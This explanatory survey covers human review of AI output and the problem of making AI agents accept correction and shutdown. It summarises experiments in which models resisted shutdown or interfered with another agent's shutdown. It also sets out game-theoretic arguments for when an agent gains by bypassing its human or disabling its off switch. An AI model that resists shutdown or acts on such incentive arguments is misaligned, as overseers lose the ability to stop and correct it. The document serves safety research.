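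Debate has the same weakness, particularly when both debaters are copies of one model. If neither knows that the battery's additive fails in the cold, the judge will hear a well-argued debate that omits the problem. Changing the judge doesn't always help either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write misleading answers for one AI judge, and those answers also scored well on a widely used test with a different judge.

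Adding more judges may bring little improvement. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Variety among judges seems to matter more than their number. Carro and colleagues gave about half the judges on each seven-member panel a false starting belief, then let the panel discuss the debate it had read. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with different personas. On panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. To choose the best mix for a job, a company would need to know which mistakes each model makes on it, and it can't learn that from questions whose answers nobody knows.

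## How well do people perform as reviewers?

Most of the checks described so far end with a person's decision, such as a chemist approving an assumption, a referee rejecting a paper, or a judge picking the winner of a debate. People usually judge better with an AI system's help than without it. But they follow some of its wrong advice, and on average the person and the system together do worse than the better of the two would alone.

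### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as errors of commission and errors of omission. An engineer at the bus company makes an error of commission if she follows the agent's advice to charge a cold cell too fast, and an error of omission if she overlooks a swollen cell because the monitoring software raised no alarm.

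In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished automation bias, adopting a machine's advice without checking it independently, from complacency, a tendency to rely on such advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that they explained both as problems of attention. People have limited attention and shift it away from a machine that seems reliable. This is usually sensible, which makes the habit hard to break. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people may miss the signs of an error or assume that the machine's judgement is better than their own.

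Rare errors make the problem worse. Suppose the agent makes one bad purchase order in every 500 and a manager checks 100 a day. She sees about one bad order a week, so she gets little practice at recognising them. If she misses one, she may not hear about it for months. She could approve every order unread and be right 99.8% of the time, so her accuracy is a poor measure of whether she is paying attention. Even a careful reviewer will mostly raise false alarms. If she catches 80% of the bad orders and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones, about six of every seven orders she stops will be fine. Her colleagues will learn to doubt her, which gives her a reason to stop fewer orders.

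### Following wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

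When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions may also have differed in other ways. Still, checking that a source agrees with an answer does not establish that the answer is right.

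In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved an expert to the other side of a 25% threshold. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

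Explanations do not reliably protect people from bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased answer did no better after the researchers showed them the model's chain of thought. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

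### When the pair does worse than the AI system alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

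An earlier analysis by the same researchers, covering 106 experiments, found that the result depended on whether the person or the AI system was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), when the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, and when the AI system was better, the pair did worse than the AI system by 0.54. In one decision task described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%.

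A little arithmetic shows how a reviewer can make a good system worse. In 1,000 cases, a system with 73% accuracy gives 730 right answers and 270 wrong ones. If the reviewer spoils 10% of the right answers and corrects 12% of the wrong ones, the pair loses 73 and gains 32, which leaves about 69%. In general, if the system's accuracy is p, the reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, review raises accuracy only when

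c × (1 − p) > s × p

When a system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer raises its accuracy only if the share of its errors she corrects (c) is more than 99 times the share of its right answers she changes to wrong ones (s). Even if she corrected every error, she would lower the system's accuracy if she spoiled more than one in 99 of its right answers.

The formula counts all errors equally, but people often keep a reviewer to catch the few errors that matter most. If the manager delays ten good solvent orders and prevents one fire, the company has done well. The averages also hide large differences between experiments. *Confirmation bias* points out that the earlier analysis found no overall loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and its human audits were small.

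Medical trials show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, found that AI help improved diagnosis, but again the clinicians with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. CORA was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated its citations, so the physicians who used it might have scored higher by accepting all its recommendations.

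### Do reviewers lose their skills?

A reviewer who relies on an AI system may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed over 2,000 examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the software was introduced. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

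The patients in the two periods differed in age and sex, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Other objections are harder to answer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths even if they had never used AI. The centres may also have changed other procedures at the same time. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits.

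Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, preferred the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put their effort into other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if nobody maintains the skills they need when the software fails. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

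A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before and 30.0% after. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Polish situation is more relevant to people who review AI output, since they will rarely have a long break from AI before they need their own judgement.

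### What happens when the work doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

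| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that received a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Reviewers may have read those changes carefully before approving them, so this doesn't prove carelessness. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers were still paying attention to AI-written changes, but there was more code than they could discuss.

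The company merged about the same share of proposals as before, and it did not revert, or undo, a larger share of them. The steady merge rate is weak evidence, because an automated or lenient reviewer can approve bad code as easily as good code. The steady revert rate is better evidence, because developers would have had to undo more changes if weaker review had let in many that obviously broke the product.

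But developers can revert only what they notice, and some faults are too rare to affect the revert rate much. Suppose developers normally revert 1% of changes, and dangerous security holes rise from one in 10,000 changes to five. Even if the developers found and reverted every hole, the rate would rise only to 1.04%. He and colleagues therefore treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against hidden defects or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

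This was one company that was unusually committed to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did show it. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

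### Hearing the system's own case

A reviewer often asks the system to justify its work, and current systems are very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on British policy issues in written conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. An AI system lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching when it had to write messages of human length at human speed.

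The amount of information seems to explain this. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a restricted one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which conversations contained more falsehoods.

If the purchasing manager asks the agent why it wants a new solvent and gets 37 claims, checking them at ten minutes each would take her over six hours. If she checks only a few, the rest may still influence her. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that won't help a manager who has to approve the order today. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and an engineer with test results in front of her may be harder to sway. Even so, a company could limit the length of the agent's case and have the reviewer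 look at the test results before reading it.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring a human reviewer can do harm. His premise is that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. If so, the requirement makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safe. A government agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject or repair, and avoid responsibility for the results. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag fraud, and a caseworker has to approve 200 flags a day, which leaves her about two minutes for each. When a family wrongly loses its income, the office can blame the caseworker who approved the flag.

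The experiments support part of Green's premise. People follow wrong advice, and when a system is more accurate than its users, they often make its results less accurate. But the physicians who used CORA rejected its wrong answers in about two-thirds of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Reviewers can therefore catch some errors, at least when they know the subject and have time to think. A caseworker may also hear facts from the family that the software never had, and a test of accuracy on fixed cases would not measure that advantage.

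Van de Sande and colleagues, writing about medicine, think institutions can preserve meaningful human control if they deliberately maintain people's skills. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance both with and without AI. Similar measurement in government would also answer much of Green's objection, because an agency that had to publish the share of errors its reviewers catch could not treat their presence as proof of safety. If its caseworkers caught only 5% of wrongful flags, it would have to repair the software or stop using it.

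### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Asking people to decide before they see the AI system's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. But some over-reliance remains. Chanda's physicians recorded their own answers first and still gave up 15 of 23 correct ones when a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake. The experts in the tumour study had also made initial estimates.

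Results for explanations are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it, but only when checking the AI system's output was easier than doing the task alone. For example, if an explanation points to a line in a table, the reviewer can look up that line. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations. They also found better results where the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

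Planting errors would address the rarity problem, although none of the experiments above tested this. If the bus company added ten fake bad orders to every 500 real ones, the manager would see about eleven bad orders a week instead of one, and could find out immediately whether she had caught each fake. After a year, the company could estimate her detection rate from about 500 results. If she really caught 80% of the fakes, the estimate would usually be within four percentage points of that. However, it would apply only to the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant, and the company would have to make sure that nobody sent the fake orders.

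The evidence for smaller workloads is indirect. In the tumour study, removing time pressure did not reduce the number of harmful reversals, but it seemed to make them less severe. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. Van de Sande et al. propose regular practice with the AI system switched off. The Norwegian results give some hope that this could work, but testing it would require a trial comparing doctors with and without such practice.

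## Would a capable system let people switch it off?

A reviewer who finds a serious fault in an AI agent's work may need to stop the agent before it does anything else. Ordinary software stops when somebody ends the process or cuts the power. An agent that plans ahead and works on the same computers as its operators might have the ability and a reason to interfere with its off switch.

### The argument from goals

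In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that staying in operation is a useful step towards almost any goal, so a machine could try to preserve itself without a survival instinct. Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts these arguments with the view that an AI system would resist being switched off only if somebody had programmed it to protect itself.

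Suppose the bus company asks an agent to finish a charging plan for its depots by Friday. The agent has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that an engineer will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it could disable the switch with no downside, its chance would rise to 90%. Disabling the switch would then be the better plan for finishing on time, even if the agent doesn't care about its own existence.

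The argument depends on five premises:

- The agent has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
- It is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running.
- It can tell that people may switch it off, and it can do something about this.
- Nothing else it values, such as following instructions, outweighs the gain from resisting.
- It treats the goal as settled, so an attempt to stop it does not count as evidence that it is doing the wrong thing.

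A few goals give an agent the opposite incentive, to cause its own shutdown. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, therefore asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that an agent will make pressing less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens after pressing. Most of the conditions are ordinary requirements of consistency, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A more disputed condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with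 the button.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the assumption that the goal is settled. In their game, a robot's goal is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which value is correct.

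| Robot's choice | If the action is good (70%) | If the action is bad (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because the person will stop the action only if it is bad, and the robot also aims to avoid bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This depends on the person's decision carrying information about whether the action is good. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

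People also make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, she blocks a good action or allows a bad one that often, and waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only when e is below 0.3. A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from waiting. It gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone else. More generally, if the robot thinks the action has a probability p of being good, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better when

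e < 1 − p

The robot should therefore defer to a person only if that person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. This result is uncomfortable because people already make more mistakes on some tasks than the systems they review. For example, the medical system CORA appears to have been right more often than the physicians who used it, so a system like it would do better in this game by acting alone.

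The result is less stark if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by giving the person a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

of allowing an action worth U, where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, so waiting is worth 5.8 and still beats acting. If the stakes are only +1 and −1, she errs 45% of the time. Acting is then worth 0.4 and waiting 0.25, so the robot wouldn't ask.

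Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against simply making a robot as unsure as possible about what people want. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one with too little confidence is not much use, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

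### When deferring no longer pays

The game assumes that asking the person does not reduce the payoff. In the example, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 3 more than acting, so the robot has no reason to wait if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 3. The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act.

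A capable system may also know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can give it a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code was written for an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system her computer runs. All four combinations of code and computer are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

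| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but cannot say which code it has, the user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking, and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. Running old code without asking is better for both on average, even though it sometimes produces a result the user would have refused.

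If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. But giving the person only some more information, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. An AGI that designs battery cells could not pass on everything it has observed in a form that an engineer could absorb, so it would be more like the assistant that cannot explain which code it has.

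A programming mistake can remove a system's incentive to let people switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The person knows which case it is. One system in ten has a sign error and values the risky option at +54 in the bad case. A faulty system is uncertain about which case it faces, as recommended in the off-switch game, but it prefers the risky option in both, so no instruction from the person can change its choice. A faulty system faces the bad case in 5% of games, which lowers the average result across all games by 2.5. The other 95% can raise that average by at most 1.9, so people lose by using the system.

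Carey objects that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but the reassuring theorem assumes they have not. Uncertainty helps only if the system is uncertain about whatever the designers got wrong. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning what people want, or might doubt that the person's response would reveal it.

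Later work has made the model more general, but its results still depend on the system's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will.

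Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group when each takes account of what the others will do. A company that tested each of its agents alone could miss this problem.

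### The sceptical case

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems will resist shutdown in some situations. He disputes the stronger claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that will obey a request to stop doing something that would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This claim often appears in arguments for existential risk, the risk of such a disaster.

He starts with the premise that staying on serves the agent's goal. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and a step that serves one may damage others. Most goals would also suffer in a catastrophe. For example, an agent that wants a city's buses to run on time would gain nothing from human extinction. Defenders of the stronger claim would have to show that agents will care very little about human welfare, or that other goals will outweigh it.

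This is a fair demand, but the agent also has to recognise the danger. Carey's faulty system expects an excellent result from the option that leads to disaster. An agent could care about the passengers and still resist an engineer who had noticed a fault the agent had missed.

Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and that the request can change those preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but will drop it when told to. An urgent request should make an agent think it more likely that carrying on would be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also no longer be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button, so one of the theorem's conditions would fail.

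Part of this reply relies on the reasoning of the off-switch game and shares its weaknesses. The request is a useful warning only if the agent believes that the person may know something it doesn't. The more capable the agent, and the better its record against human reviewers, the less reason it has to believe this. An agent that valued obedience for its own sake would avoid the problem, but developers would have to know how to train one. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that sometimes disobeying is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

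Another argument is that training can leave an agent's values undecided. In a 2023 theorem, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider an agent that faces a situation unlike any in its training and can either shut down or move to states where it keeps operating. Many sets of values would have produced the same good behaviour in training, and Krakovna and Kramár treat them all as equally likely. For each set that favours shutdown, swapping two of the rewards gives another that favours continuing, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. If there are many ways to continue, few of the possible sets of values favour shutdown.

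Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because she has never seen one. Current models also generalise from familiar cases to new ones, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour some unfamiliar ones. He is right that the assumption is implausible, and without it the theorem gives little reason to expect resistance. But his reply doesn't establish what a model has learned. If its training rewarded it for finishing tasks despite obstacles and seldom included a request to stop, it might keep working in a new situation when told to stop. Thorstad agrees that including more shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

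He also warns that if developers fear resistance too much, they could choose designs that make agents less useful. Whether the fear is exaggerated depends partly on how real models behave.

### What the experiments found

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts.

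Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their work. It fell to 2% when they told the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions still left unclear whether solving the problems or allowing a shutdown mattered more. In their version of the experiment, they told three leading models how to shut themselves down and that shutdown took priority, and all resistance disappeared. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which would be surprising if the models had a strong desire to survive.

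These results are evidence against a survival instinct, but the argument from goals does not depend on one. It predicts that a model with an unfinished task will tend to avoid interruption, as the models in the original experiment did. The clearer instructions may have worked by giving obedience more weight than the task, which is the premise that Thorstad says defenders overlook. The disagreement is therefore mostly about future models, and the experiment cannot settle it. Resistance is a manageable fault if developers can always put obedience first with a sentence or two. But longer training on difficult tasks may strengthen the tendency to finish them, in which case a sentence that works today may not work on a later model.

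Thorstad adds that the study used only one task, that nothing harmful depended on it, and that most of the resistance left after the first instruction came from a single model. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the results, but weaker reasons to be confident that a new model will allow shutdown, since an operator may not know in advance which wording it needs.

In September 2026, Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested whether agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. Financial Express reports that across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

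The argument from goals does not easily explain this result, because the agents had no task that a shutdown would interrupt. The researchers had told them only to explore their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). Agents interfered less on behalf of an agent they did not know. Researchers at the University of California, who had earlier observed similar behaviour and called it "peer preservation", suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may copy the human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a model could resist a shutdown because of patterns in its training text, even without a goal that the shutdown would frustrate.

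Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference, and presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably. These results are encouraging for companies whose agents do ordinary work. But etailment also reports that the rate of interference rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. A company that used AI agents to supervise other agents and switch them off when necessary would be closer to that case.

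In artificial tests like these, models often suspect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into the record of an agent's ordinary work to reduce this problem. The agent also gets a tool for checking the request's digital signature. Without this tool, ignoring the request might be sensible, since an attacker could have forged it.

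Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of programming work, with six shutdown scenarios and requests at ten points. The highest rate of resistance was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, on one of the collections. That is far below the 88% to 95% in Schlatter's first experiment, although the models and the definitions of resistance differ. Even at 11.7%, an operator would meet resistance to more than one genuine request in nine. No model complied fully in every scenario. Results also varied considerably between models and settings, so a good result on one type of work would not guarantee the same on another.

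## Can a system be designed to accept correction and shutdown?

Developers can test whether a finished system resists shutdown, but they would rather build one that has no reason to resist. Some researchers look for goals or learning rules under which an agent gains nothing by resisting. AI companies mostly train their models to accept people's decisions, and rely on them to keep doing so in situations the training did not cover.

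### The four requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what a corrigible agent must do:

- It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other systems.

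An agent at the bus company that stops whenever an engineer presses the button could still fail the other three requirements. It might have persuaded her that an alarm was false, so that she never pressed the button. It might have noticed a loose wire in the button and kept quiet. Or it might have left a program running on the depot's computers that the button doesn't stop.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. They reject the alternative of penalising each kind of bad behaviour, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent that gains from misleading people would still have a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception misses.

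### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, is meant to remove the agent's incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown by making shutdown and normal operation equally valuable to it. Suppose the agent scores 100 for finishing a charging plan and 10 for shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button. A press would lower its score by 90 points, so it has a reason to prevent one. If shutdown were worth 150 instead, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm the programmers.

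Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the score for shutting down:

compensation = expected score if nobody presses − expected score for shutting down if somebody does

In this case the compensation is 100 − 10, or 90, so the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. If blocking the button took effort that lowered the plan's score to 99, the compensation would fall to 89 and the agent would get 99 either way, so it leaves the button alone. Once the button is pressed, the compensation is fixed, and the agent still does best by shutting down.

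But the same sum gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent has to write software for the depot's chargers. Making the chargers respond to the button takes extra work, which lowers the plan's score by 1. If they don't respond, they keep running after someone presses the button, an outcome the programmers rate at −1,000.

| | Chargers obey the button | Chargers ignore it |
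|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Score for the shutdown itself | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses chargers that ignore the button, because the compensation makes up for all the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that it does this no matter how small the inconvenience and how bad the failed shutdown.

The compensation also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. In one example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the button stays unpressed only on heads and the compensation on tails matches that score. An agent that could not reach its button might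 commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about the button might solve this problem. They consider the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied how people could interrupt a trial-and-error learner without teaching it to avoid interruption. Suppose a depot robot earns a reward of 10 for unloading parts in the yard and 6 for sorting parts in the shed. On half of its trips to the yard, staff take over and send it back before it can unload. If the robot counts those trips as earning 0, it values the yard at 5 on average and learns to stay in the shed, where nobody interrupts it.

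Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning adds the value of the best next action.
- SARSA adds the value of the next action that the robot actually takes.

In the yard the best next action is unloading, so Q-learning values the trip at 10 even when staff stop the robot from unloading. SARSA values it at 5, the average of 10 for unloading and 0 for going back. Programmers can correct this by making SARSA use the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interfered. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives Q-learning and a modified SARSA as examples of safely interruptible algorithms.

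This works if an interruption only replaces one of the robot's actions with another. If staff switched the robot off before it reached the yard on half of its trips, it would earn nothing more on those trips, and Q-learning would also value the trip at 5. An agent that plans ahead raises a different problem, because it can predict from what it knows about the depot that staff will stop it in the yard, even if nobody ever has. A rule about learning from past interruptions therefore does not remove its reason to avoid future ones.

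### Why indifference is fragile

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, that explain why it is hard to stop an agent caring about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a run that ends today with 100 buses charged and a run that ends tomorrow with 150. If either run improves by a single bus, the agent will prefer that run and have a reason to cause or resist shutdown. Almost any new information will end this indifference.

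Another of Thornley's theorems shows that a more patient agent, one that cares more about the distant future, will give up more now to control its shutdown button. This is a problem for developers, because patience is useful in an agent that works on long projects.

The theorems about indifference assume that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that if it has no preference between two options, slightly improving either one will make the agent prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

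Thornley proposes training agents to have a much wider gap of this kind. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length, but not between runs of different lengths, however much one of them was improved. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

### How the proposal would work

Thornley illustrates the idea with an agent whose training has gone wrong and that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or resist and lose one paperclip.

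| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the run ends after one period | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it does | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that the run ends after two periods | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if it does | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

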